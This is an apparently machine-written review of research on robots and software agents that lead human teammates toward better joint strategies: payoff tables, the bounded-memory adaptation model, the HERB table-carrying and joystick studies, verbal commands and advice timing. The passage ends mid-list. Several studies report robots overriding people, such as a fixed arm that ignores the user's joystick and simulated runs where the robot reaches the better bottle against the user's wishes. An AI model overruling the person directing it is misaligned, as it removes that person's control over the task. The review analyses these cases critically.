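# Steering Suboptimal Human Teammates Toward Better Joint Performance

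## What it means to steer a teammate

In human-robot collaboration, robots work with people on shared tasks, such as assembling parts in a factory, carrying furniture, or helping someone with a disability pick up a bottle. Software agents that play games with people face much the same problems, and researchers often use games because the score measures how well the team does. Most of these systems adapt to the person by observing them, predicting their next move and fitting their own actions around it. This works well if the person already has a good way of doing the task. If there is a better way, the system can also try to steer the person toward it.

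Steering means choosing actions or words to change what a partner does or plans, not only to respond to it. Joint performance is the score of the human-machine team as a whole, not of either member alone. A suboptimal partner is a person whose current play serves the task's stated goal less well than another strategy that this particular person could carry out. The task's designer sets that goal, which may not be the person's own.

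### Two ways to do one task

Suppose a person and a robot repeat a task for many rounds. In each round, both choose at the same moment between two ways to do it, A and B. Each way is a convention, meaning it succeeds only if both follow it. The team earns the following in each round.

| | Person does A | Person does B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does A | 3 | 0 |
| Robot does B | 0 | 4 |

The person has always done A. A robot that plays a best response picks the action that does best assuming its partner's behaviour is fixed. Here A earns 3 and B earns 0, so the robot does A. The person sees this, makes the same comparison and stays with A. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair keeps earning 3 a round although 4 is available. Predicting the person better would not help, because the robot already correctly predicts that they will do A.

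To lead the person from A to B, the robot has to give up some reward at first. Suppose the person always gives the best reply to the robot's previous move. If the robot plays B from the start, the team earns nothing in the first round and 4 in each later round, because the person then plays B too. Over n rounds the team earns 4(n − 1), compared with 3n for staying with A. The totals are equal at four rounds, and leading earns more from the fifth on. A person who responds to more of the robot's past moves takes longer to switch. They switch once B makes up more than 3/7 of the rounds they remember, which takes two rounds of B for a memory of three rounds and five for a memory of ten. In general, if the team earns nothing for d rounds while the robot leads, the task must run for more than 4d rounds for leading to earn more than staying with A.

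Some people will not follow the robot at all. If the robot tries B for two rounds and then gives up on a person who has not followed, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that the person follows after one round exceeds 6/(n + 2), where n is the number of rounds to play. That threshold is 50% with ten rounds and 10% with 58. Trying to steer quite stubborn people is therefore worthwhile in long tasks but rarely in short ones.

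Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, worked out the general problem for software agents that share a goal but have no common programmer and no means of talking. In their example each side has three options, the pair is stuck at 25 a round, and 40 is available. The leading agent can jump straight to its half of the best pair, which earns 0 for one round and 40 from then on. It can also go by way of the middle option, which earns 10, then 33, then 40. Measured as the shortfall from 40, and counting the opening round at 25, the jump costs 55 and the detour 52, so the slower route wins. With a teammate who replies to the last three moves the order reverses, and the jump costs 95 against 96 for the detour. (The paper prints 106 for the detour, but its own definition of cost gives 96.)

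Detours of this kind are common in larger problems. Among 1,000 random payoff tables with three options a side, Stone and colleagues found 44 in which a detour was best from at least one starting point. With ten options a side, the number was 928 by their counts. A teammate who sometimes acts at random also changes the target, because the agent then needs an action with a tolerable payoff whatever the teammate does. In one of their tables, raising the share of random actions from 30% to 40% made it better to aim for a pair of actions worth 99 than for the pair worth 100. Agmon and Stone (2012) showed in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* that one agent may be unable to lead several teammates to the best joint action. It then does best by leading them through the best repeating cycle of joint actions it can reach.

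All the calculations in the 2009 paper assume that the leading agent knows its teammate's rule with certainty, but a robot that has just met a person does not have that certainty.

### Reward, policy and the part the robot cannot see

Engineers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four components: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. The reward is a number measuring success at the task, here 3, 4 or 0. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues note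 that γ can also represent the chance that the task continues for another round.

The two-strategy task fits this form if the state is the robot's last move, since that move determines what the person does next. Staying with A is worth 3/(1 − γ), and leading to B is worth 4γ/(1 − γ). Leading is better when γ is above 3/4, that is, when the chance of the task ending after any given round is below one in four. A robot can therefore stay with A because it gives future rewards too little weight, or because it models the person as doing A whatever the robot does. In the second case, it won't try B however far ahead it plans.

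An MDP assumes that the agent can see the whole state. In the partially observable version, or POMDP, the agent instead gets observations, which are clues that depend on the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after every observation. In work on steering, the hidden part is usually the partner's latent strategy, a plan or habit that the agent must infer from the partner's actions.

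Suppose a robot's teammate is equally likely to be one of two kinds of person. One always intends A, and the other always intends the best reply to the robot's last move. Both slip and do the opposite one time in ten. As long as the robot does A, both kinds do A nine times in ten, so the robot learns nothing about which kind it has. If the robot does B once and the person then does B, the probability that they are the responsive kind rises to 90%. If they do A, it falls to 10%. The losing move that can lead the person to B therefore also gives the robot its information. Kaelbling and colleagues build this into the framework, which doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both.

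Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, turned the same idea into a planning method. Their robot looks for situations in which people with different goals would make different next moves, and weighs the value of reaching one against progress on the task. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. Their model assumes that a person's goal stays constant, so the robot's influence can reveal the goal but not change it.

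To change a partner's plan, an agent needs a model in which the partner's hidden strategy can change. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) use a model in which the partner's next strategy depends on their current strategy, the situation and the agent's actions. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) treats collaboration more generally, as a two-player game in which each side lacks some information about the other. A robot assistant adopts the person's reward as its own and learns their preferences, while a robot acting as an equal partner pursues its own reward because it may have information the person lacks. When it plans, the partner robot also accounts for how its actions change the person's. The next section describes such a robot, which estimates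 each person's adaptability, the probability that they switch to the strategy it is showing them.

### Why people play below their best

The equal-partner robot needs to be right that the person's play is suboptimal, and knowing why helps. In the two-strategy task, watching the person doesn't reveal the reason, because they keep doing A under every explanation.

Missing information is the simplest case. The person may not know that B is worth 4, or may know it and doubt that the robot will do its half. Stone and colleagues name both as possible reasons a teammate is stuck. Hong and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of poor play in a cooking game. They made some soups worth more and, in the games they recorded, told only one of the two players about the change. Showing or telling the person what they are missing should be enough to correct the problem.

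Habit and bias are harder to change. Hong and colleagues describe a cook who starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because they are nearby, although the meal would be ready sooner if the robot made the salad and the cook plated the main course. Such a person may agree that plating is better and still go back to the tomatoes, so a robot may have to keep making the better action easier for some time, for example by putting a plate within reach.

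Limited skill can change which strategy is best. If the person manages B only some of the time, and a failed attempt earns nothing, B's expected payoff is 4 times their success rate. Below a 75% success rate, that is less than 3, so A is the better choice for this pair, at least until the person has practised. A robot that uses an expert's payoffs and steers such a novice towards B lowers the team's score. By the definition above, the novice is not a suboptimal partner, because the better strategy is not yet available to them.

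A fourth possibility is that the person wants something the score leaves out, in which case doing A is not a mistake. You can't tell this from a payoff table. A later section discusses this case.

### How far the influence reaches

A machine can change a teammate's single action, their strategy for the rest of the session, or what they are able to do afterwards without the machine. Hong and colleagues show the smallest of these changes. Their agent leaves a plate on the counter near a player who is carrying an onion, and the player puts the onion down and serves the soup, but may well pick up another onion next time.

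A change of strategy lasts longer. In the same game, tomatoes can be worth more than onions, and an agent can block the person each time they head for the onions. After a while the person may stop going for them even when the path is clear. An agent that recognises the change can then spend its time on its own work instead of blocking. Hong and colleagues therefore gave their agent a running estimate of the partner's strategy, so that it would stop steering once the strategy had changed.

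A person who performs better with a robot may not have learned anything that lasts. Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled a table-clearing task in which people may revise their view of which actions are worthwhile as they see what the robot does and how it turns out. A robot that plans with this model will sometimes fail on purpose to teach the person something they would not learn from a success. Scores from the joint session can't show whether the person retains the lesson. To test that, the experimenter has to measure the person without the robot, either alone or with a new partner, and compare them with people who never worked with the robot.

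### When a gain counts as steering

Suppose a team with a new robot scores higher than a team with an old one. The new robot may do its own share of the work better, it may understand the person better and adapt to them more smoothly, or the person may have changed. A higher team score is necessary but not enough to show steering, because only a change in the person is evidence of it.

Hong and colleagues paired each of their agents with a scripted partner that always made the poor choice and could not be influenced. All the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the gain with real people did not come from the agent being better at its own part. They also found that the reward was much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Neither result is conclusive. An agent that only adapts better would also lose its advantage with a partner who never varies. And in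 a cooking game, the opening steps earn little whoever is playing, because the soup has to cook before anyone can deliver it. Direct evidence would be a measure of what people did early and late in the game, such as the share of tomatoes among the ingredients they picked up, along with the same measure for people whose partner did not steer them.

A team score can also rise because the machine ignores the person. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) reports an experiment, also summarised in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles, one of which was the better choice. The first version of the robot always went to the better bottle regardless of the joystick, which guaranteed the best possible score, but people trusted it least. The second only adapted, helping people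 reach whichever bottle they intended, and it scored lowest because they guided it to the worse one. The third tried to lead but gave way to people who would not follow. It scored higher than the second, and people trusted it more than the first. They trusted the second most, though not significantly more than the third. The difference in score between the third and second versions measures the gain from trying to lead, and the difference between the third and first measures how much of the possible score was given up to keep people's trust.

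The choice of adapting agent also matters, since any alternative looks good compared with a weak one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the usual way to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Researchers generate a population of simulated partners and train one agent as a common best response to all of them, which tends to produce a generalist with a fixed strategy. Newer agents are more responsive. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents one that sorts partners into types from recorded play and estimates during the game which type it has met. It outscored earlier agents with human partners in a modified version of the cooking game Overcooked. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses the same main components. In both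 papers the agent keeps revising its estimate during play, because a partner may change strategy midway. The trained agent still plays the best response to whatever strategy it infers. With a person who keeps to A, that earns at most 3 a round, and a steering agent has to average more than this, including the rounds it lost on the way to B.

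## A table-carrying robot that guides people to a better route

The number of rounds a robot loses by leading depends on how readily the person follows. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the robot estimate this while doing the task. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) developed the method further and added experiments. In their main example, a person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. The robot, HERB, has a forward-facing sensor and sees the door only in the first position, so the researchers treat that position as the better one. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the other. If the partners turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

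### A model of how people switch

The bounded-memory adaptation model describes how a person behaves in this situation. A mode specifies what both partners do in each situation, and the table task has two modes, one for each direction. The model assumes that people look back only over the last k steps, following Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It finds the mode that each partner followed most often over those steps. If the two modes differ, the person's next action comes from the robot's mode with probability α and from their own with probability 1 − α. The person's adaptability, α, ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at once. The model also allows a small chance of a random action.

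The choice of k affects how accurately the robot judges whether a person will adapt. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1. Sometimes the person and the robot gave way to each other at the same moment, and the person then went back to their original direction. The robot had just tried that direction, so with a one-step memory it inferred that the person was copying it. It therefore treated a person who was insisting on their own direction as adaptable, and did not give way. This happened in 23% of the samples, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With k set to 3, the robot judged such people correctly. A longer memory requires more computation, because the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with k.

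### What it costs to insist

In the two-strategy task, the team earns 3 a round if both do A, 4 if both do B, and nothing if they mismatch. Suppose the person starts with A, the robot always does B, and the person switches with probability α after each mismatch. The team then has 1/α mismatched rounds on average, which is two if α is 0.5 and ten if α is 0.1. As in the earlier example, the robot breaks even when the task lasts four times as long as the mismatches, or 4/α rounds. That is about 8 rounds at an α of 0.5 and 40 at an α of 0.1. These are averages, but at an α of 0.1 about a third of people would still be doing A after ten chances to switch.

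In a task of 20 rounds, a robot that knew α could insist with people whose α is above about 0.2 and follow the others. A robot that doesn't know α can learn it from how people respond. Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot start by treating five possible values of α as equally likely. Each time the person sees the robot do B and still does A, the probability shifts towards the low values.

| Times the person has refused | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance they switch next |
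|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

The robot can use the last column and the number of rounds left to decide whether to try B again. With r rounds to go, the team earns 4r points if the person switches now. If they don't, the team earns nothing this round and 3 points in each later round, with the robot back on A. Trying again is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above 3/(r + 3). In a 20-round task, a robot using this rule gives up after the third refusal. Its expected total is about 66 points, compared with 60 for a robot that always follows and 57 for one that always insists. This calculation leaves out the small chance that the person switches just as the robot gives up. Always insisting does worst because one person in five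 never switches, and the team then earns nothing.

HERB plans in the same way, but its task is more complicated. It uses a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP in which the robot can see most of the state. It sees the angle of the table and the recent modes, and only α is hidden. With 734 visible situations and five values of α, the model has 3,670 states. The reward comes only when the table reaches one of the two final positions, so the discount factor penalises delay. HERB always began by turning the table the better way and gave in once it was confident that the person would not adapt. It had to give in to finish the task, because a stubborn person can stop the table from moving.

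Nikolaidis and colleagues also point out that in a task with several stages, such a robot might disagree with a person who is right. It might do this at a stage where disagreement does little harm, to learn how adaptable the person is before a stage where disagreement would do more. The person would then lose time to help the robot plan for later stages.

### The table study

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested HERB online with 69 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person first chose which way to turn the table. To encourage the worse choice, the researchers told participants that the table was already turned slightly in that direction, and they excluded anyone who still chose the robot's direction. Participants then clicked buttons to turn the table. If HERB chose the same direction, a video showed the table turning. If not, the table stayed in place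 and participants saw a message that they and HERB had tried to turn it in different directions.

One group worked with a fixed robot that always turned the table the better way. Another worked with the adaptive robot, which led at first and then gave way to people who refused. A third group cross-trained with HERB, which first turned the table the better way, then swapped roles with the person to learn their preference, and finally used what it had learned to do the task with them.

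Everyone in the fixed group ended up turning the table the better way, because they could not finish otherwise. In the adaptive group, 57% did so in the final trial, compared with 26% of the cross-trained group. If the two robots had the same effect, a gap this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments (p = 0.036). The percentages and the test result are consistent with 13 of 23 people in the adaptive group and 6 of 23 in the cross-trained group. The cross-trained group had also seen HERB turn the table the better way in its first trial, so the seven-person difference is a gain over a robot that shows the better way once and then follows.

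The researchers counted how many people adopted the better way but did not report completion times or a team score. They assumed that facing the door was better and did not test this by moving a table through a door.

### The joystick version

In the joystick experiment with two bottles, the person can't block the robot as they can with a table, so a robot that only maximised the score would ignore them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* therefore adds a penalty for each step on which the robot seems to be heading for a different bottle from the person. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the worse one 10. The designers set the penalty at 0.32 per step, so the extra point offset about three steps of disagreement.

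The penalty is smaller if the person can't tell which bottle the robot is heading for. In one example from Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot starts by moving its arm straight ahead and checks whether the person keeps pushing the joystick to one side. This can also let the robot reach the better bottle without persuading the person. In simulations, some users who would never change their minds began by pushing the joystick forwards. By the time the robot had worked out that they were stubborn, its arm was already close to the better bottle, so it kept going. Those runs scored higher because the robot overruled the person, so they don't count as steering.

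In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the experimenters asked 51 people which bottle they wanted, then made the other one the better choice. When the robot tried to lead, 9 of 16 people went to the better bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. When the robot only followed, 2 of 17 people changed bottles. All but one of those who changed with the leading robot gave a reason connected with what the robot did, which is direct evidence that people changed their plans because of the robot. The gain in points was small by design, since a team that always reached the better bottle would score only 10% more than a team that never did.

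### Failing in order to show a limit

In the bounded-memory model, a person either takes over the robot's whole plan or keeps their own. Often the person should do something else, such as emptying a bottle that the robot can't lift when it is full. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath, et al., 2017) studies such a task, in which a person and a robot clear a table together. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot puts bottles in a red one. The robot does not know where a third bin is, so it may bump into that bin and knock the blue one off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle while there is water in it. The person does not know about either problem at the start. The team's reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round.

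| | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person picks the best reply to the robot's action given their current beliefs about the payoffs. At first they expect no trouble and only clear the cups. After each round, they have a 0.9 probability of learning the true payoffs of the action the robot has just taken, and they learn nothing about its other actions. α now stands for this probability rather than the person's willingness to copy the robot.

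Over three rounds, a robot that acts on what the person believes at the start does nothing and earns 6. If it takes the nearest bottle every time, it earns about 6.8 on average. If it tries for both bottles every time, it fails in the first round and earns nothing, but it averages 3.6 in the second and almost 4 in the third, for a total of about 7.6. The best plan is therefore to fail on purpose in the first round, so the person sees that they need to empty the bottle.

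Nikolaidis and colleagues also proved that if a robot can see whether the person has learned, it should do its teaching at the start. Once the person knows the payoffs of one of the robot's actions, the robot should keep to the best action they know until the end. Teaching them a better one later would bring less benefit than teaching it earlier, because fewer rounds would remain. This result also makes the plan quick to compute. If the robot can't see whether the person has learned, it has to track whether each of its m actions is untried, perhaps learned or learned, which gives 3ᵐ states.

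The researchers tested the model against a simpler one in which a person who learns anything learns the whole table. A robot with the simpler model starts with the nearest bottle, which still earns 1 point, and then goes for both. It expects this plan to earn about 8.6 points. But a person who has only seen the bin fall has no reason to empty the bottle, so the second round fails too. If people learn one action at a time, the plan earns about 4.6 points.

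Sixty people from a university campus played three rounds each. The robot with the more realistic model scored 42% more than the simpler robot when both had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked the person after each round and gave the robot the answer. When the robots had to infer it, six of the ten people working with the simpler robot did not empty the bottle in the second round. With the more realistic robot, 73% had learned to empty it by then, fewer than the 90% assumed in the model, and everyone had by the third round.

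The 42% is the benefit of a better model of how people learn, not the benefit of steering, since both robots were trying to change what the person did. On the paper's payoffs, the expected gain over a robot that does nothing is about 26%. People also learned from the experimenter as well as from the robot's failure, because the experimenter told them that it had failed and briefly explained motor torque. In simulations, the advantage shrank with more rounds, because people eventually learned the true payoffs either way. The researchers interviewed participants afterwards but reported no trust ratings, so the study doesn't show how people feel about a robot that fails deliberately.

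### Did people still trust the robot?

In the table study, participants rated their agreement with "HERB is trustworthy" on a five-point scale after the task. They rated the adaptive robot higher than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the collaboration had gone. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the adaptive robot with the cross-trained one using a non-inferiority test, which checks that one rating is not lower than another by more than a set margin, here half a point. The adaptive robot passed this test on trust, even after a correction for running several tests, which is better evidence of similar trust than a failure to find a difference.

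In the joystick study, the claim that people trusted the leading robot about as much as the following one is based on a test that failed to detect a difference. The leading robot averaged 3.94 out of 5 on two trust questions, with a standard error of 0.18. If ratings of the following robot varied as much, the test could have detected only a difference of about 0.6 or more, so people could have trusted the leading robot half a point less without the study showing it.

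The comparison with the fixed robot has a different weakness. The experimenters warned people who worked with the leading and following robots that the robot had a mind of its own and might not obey the joystick. The paper mentions no such warning for the fixed robot, which ignored the joystick completely. People may therefore have trusted that robot less partly because its behavior surprised them.

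Average ratings also combine people the robot led with people it gave way to. Nikolaidis and colleagues separated the two groups in a further table study, in which 43 people each worked with the adaptive robot for two pairs of trials. Those who held out in the first pair trusted HERB more afterwards, which makes sense because it had given in to them. Those who adapted rated it highly from the start and continued to rate it about the same. This is the best evidence in these studies that leading people did not reduce their trust. However, people who began with more trust in HERB and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt, so the robot mostly led people who were already inclined to defer to it. We can't tell from the ratings how the others would have felt if HERB had led them too.

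The extra trust did not make people easier to lead. HERB started the second pair of trials without its earlier estimates and tried to lead everyone again. The share of people who turned the table the better way rose from 47% in the first pair to 53% in the second, which was not a significant change. Everyone who had adapted in the first pair stayed with the better way, but only 13% of those who had not adapted switched to it. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, and they already knew that their way worked.

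The researchers then had people pass the robot in a hallway, where the two had to end up on opposite sides. They set the robot's preferred side to conflict with the person's choice. Neither side was better, so the task measured people's willingness to follow the robot, not any gain from following it. Of 65 people who did only this task, 48% switched sides. Another 58 people did the table task first. Of those who had not adapted to the robot in the table task, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either, and some explained that they expected HERB to give way because it had done so before. Only half of those who had adapted in the table task adapted again in the hallway. The model treats α as fixed during a task, but these results suggest that it depends partly on what people have learned to expect from the robot. The section on air hockey and lane merging covers influence that fades over repeated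 meetings.

The experiment lasted a few trials. *Becoming Team Members*, a paper on how people and robots learn to work together, observes that research on mutual adaptation often focuses on short, single interactions. Nikolaidis and colleagues worried about trust partly because people may stop using a robot they distrust. Letting participants choose whether to work with the robot again would have tested this concern more directly than having them rate it.

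We also can't tell much from the ratings about whether people knew the robot was leading them. Some people who resisted the fixed robot called it "stubborn". With the adaptive robot, 26% of people commented that it had tried to anticipate them or had understood which way they wanted to go. A few people guessed that HERB wanted to face the door. Several of those who adapted thought that there was no room to turn the other way, or that the robot could not move backwards. Someone who gives way because they think the robot is stuck is helping it, and their trust rating doesn't show whether they would accept being led. HERB couldn't explain itself in these experiments, but Nikolaidis and colleagues later gave it speech, which the next section covers.

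## Telling a teammate what to do, or only acting

In the first table study, HERB used implicit steering, influence through physical or game actions alone. A robot can also make an explicit suggestion, a stated command, proposal or explanation that the person can recognise as such. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) compared the two on the same table-carrying task in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Everyone ended up turning the table the other way when the robot could ask them to, compared with about 60% when it could only act.

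### How the robot chooses between speaking and acting

The new model keeps adaptability, α, and adds compliance, c, the probability that a person switches after the robot gives a command. The researchers kept the two separate because people may respond differently to words and to actions. They estimated both from earlier participants by dividing the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements for α and commands for c. Most people who heard a command switched immediately.

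The robot starts from these estimates and revises them as it works with the person. At each step it either turns the table or speaks. Speaking takes as long as turning, so a command delays the finish.

In the simulations, the better way of turning the table earned 20 points and the worse way 15, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Suppose a person has just refused to follow the robot, and each further attempt to change their mind delays the finish by one step. Giving in now earns 15. Trying again earns 18 if it succeeds and 13.5 if it fails and the robot then gives in, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. If the robot starts with the evenly spread beliefs used in the first table study, one refusal lowers its estimate of the chance that the person will follow another action to 25%, so a silent robot should give in. But the refusal doesn't change its estimate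 of whether the person will follow a spoken command, which the model treats as a separate trait. If the robot puts that chance at 90%, giving a command earns about 17.6 on average. If the person ignores the command too, the robot gives in.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also built a version that explained itself but never gave commands. It could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task." This doesn't tell the person which way to turn, so the researchers modeled it as raising the person's adaptability. In a preliminary study, most people became very adaptable after hearing it, although some stubborn people did not change.

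### What people did when the robot spoke

The researchers recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 151, after removing those who already preferred the robot's direction, gave incomplete data or failed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to the silent robot, the commanding robot or the one that claimed to know best. Participants did the online task twice. The researchers later tested two more sentences on 52 new people each.

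| What the robot could say | People who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" (follow-up) | 94% |

The percentages and test results fit 31 of 51 people switching in the silent group, 47 of 47 in the commanding group and 42 of 53 in the group whose robot claimed to know best. The robot always acted before it spoke, so people who switched after one disagreement never heard it speak. If the commanding group resembled the silent group, about 18 of its 47 members would not have switched for a robot that only acted, but all 47 switched. The claim to know best did not do significantly better than silence after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

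Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. In an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, people trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. The test did not establish this for the robot that claimed to know best. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that this robot did not retain people's trust, but failing to establish equivalence doesn't show that people trusted it less.

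The comments are better evidence that people doubted the robot's claim. One participant wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether someone had programmed the robot to oppose them. People who heard the command tended to make excuses for the robot, such as that moving was harder for it than for them. Removing "I think" from the claim did not help significantly, and several people still thought the robot was wrong.

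The sentence about the camera did significantly better than the original claim (p = 0.024). It gave people the fact they were missing, and one participant wrote that they had preferred the other direction before they knew about the camera. Trust also rose, but not significantly. The comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers reused the original group's data and did not assign people to the two sentences at random. The 94% fits 49 of 52 people, and the difference from 47 of 47 for the command could easily be chance, so a concrete reason may work as well as a command.

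The study did not test a robot that was wrong. The 100% result therefore reflects people's willingness to obey as much as the value of the advice, in a task where obeying took one click. A test with a mistaken robot would show whether people check a stated reason more carefully than a command.

### When a message is worth its cost

The only drawback of speaking for HERB was a lost step. In a busier task, a message can also interrupt the person, and a robot that talks too much may do worse than a silent one. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) describes CommPlan, a planning method that decides whether, when and what a robot should communicate.

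The test took place in a kitchen where a person made sandwiches and a robot arm poured juice. The two could not use the same station at once. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or ask them to make the next sandwich at a particular station. The planner subtracts a penalty of 15^(1 − t/3) points for each message, where t is the number of seconds since the last one. The penalty is 15 points if the robot speaks again immediately, about 6 after one second, about 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds on. A message sent soon after another therefore has to prevent a larger loss than one sent after a pause.

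Compliance in CommPlan depends on the message and the situation. A request to use another station has an effect only while the person is collecting ingredients at the pantry, because they can't act on it at other times. The robot can also learn by asking a question, and the designers assumed people would answer 90% of the time. They set such numbers by hand because recordings of people responding to a talking robot are hard to collect.

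Fifteen people worked with each of three versions of the robot. The team lost reward for every moment until the meals were ready and for every collision.

| Robot | Team reward | Task time | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95 s | 0 |
| Fixed rules for speaking | −312 | 99 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly higher than both the robot with fixed rules for speaking and the silent robot, although its time advantage was not significant (p = 0.11) and people did not rate the three robots differently. The fixed-rule robot sent nearly as many messages as CommPlan but scored no better than the silent one. Unhelkar and colleagues take this as evidence that using speech purposefully matters more than being able to speak. However, CommPlan also chose its movements and messages together, while the other two robots planned their movements as if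 they could not speak, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of message timing.

The gain also came mostly from avoiding conflicts over space. A person who makes a sandwich at the first station isn't making a mistake, since the two stations are equally good when the robot isn't there. HERB had to change a person's preference, while CommPlan usually had to settle a choice the person didn't feel strongly about.

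### Good advice that makes things worse

An assistant that always suggests the best action can leave a person worse off than no help at all if the person follows some suggestions and ignores others. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this in a model where the person accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise falls back on their own habits.

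In their example, the person first chooses left or right. Left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced person goes left at the start and earns 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random and earn 0 on average.

An assistant that always suggests "right" gets the person to the second choice with probability α. The person then accepts again with probability α and earns 1. Otherwise, they pick at random and earn 0 on average. The expected reward is (1 − α)/2 + α².

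| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Always suggesting the best action | Allowing for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The advice is harmful whenever α is between 0 and 50%, and most harmful at 25%. If people accept the first suggestion with probability p and the second with probability q, the advice changes the expected reward by p(q − ½). When q is below one half, the advice does harm, and the harm grows as people become more likely to accept the first suggestion. The assistant in the last column suggests "left" to people who accept less than half the time, which keeps them at the safe option.

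This is a reason to estimate both whether a person can be persuaded and how they will behave afterwards. Dieckow and Murena's assistant uses the person's actions to estimate their habits and how often they accept its suggestions. The habits matter because a person may do what the assistant suggested when they would have done it anyway. Suppose an assistant thinks a person's acceptance rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and the person then does what it suggested. If they would never have done so on their own, the probability that their acceptance rate is the higher one rises from 50% to 80%. If they would have done it half the time anyway, that probability rises only to 60%.

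When simulated people in a grid world accepted 30% of suggestions or fewer, this assistant did better than one that always suggested the best action. In a related test, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often simulated people would accept its advice. Dieckow and Murena did not test any of this on real people.

An assistant can also say nothing. When Dieckow and Murena made acceptance of suggestions decline over time, their assistant saved its suggestions for critical situations. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also lets the machine stay silent. The machine accounts for how often people follow its advice and learns to advise only at critical moments.

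### Advice from language models

Language models can produce the kind of explanations that HERB's designers had to write by hand, but two studies from 2026 found that getting people to use the advice is still a problem.

In *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues (2026) had six teams, made up of 24 employees of one company, solve digital escape-room puzzles with a 20-minute limit. Each team worked once without AI, once with a "peer" that offered ideas and answered questions, and once with a "facilitator" that summarised the discussion and suggested ways to divide the work. Teams largely ignored the facilitator because its summaries repeated what they had just said. The peer gave some teams useful hints but distracted others, and some people relied on it too much. One participant compared it to a fifth person they interacted with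 alone. The results are preliminary and come from interviews and comments, so they don't show which role improved the teams' scores.

The other study did measure scores. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently, and the researchers measured how much of the largest possible gain each group achieved. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

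- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move after the player had proposed it.
- A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it.

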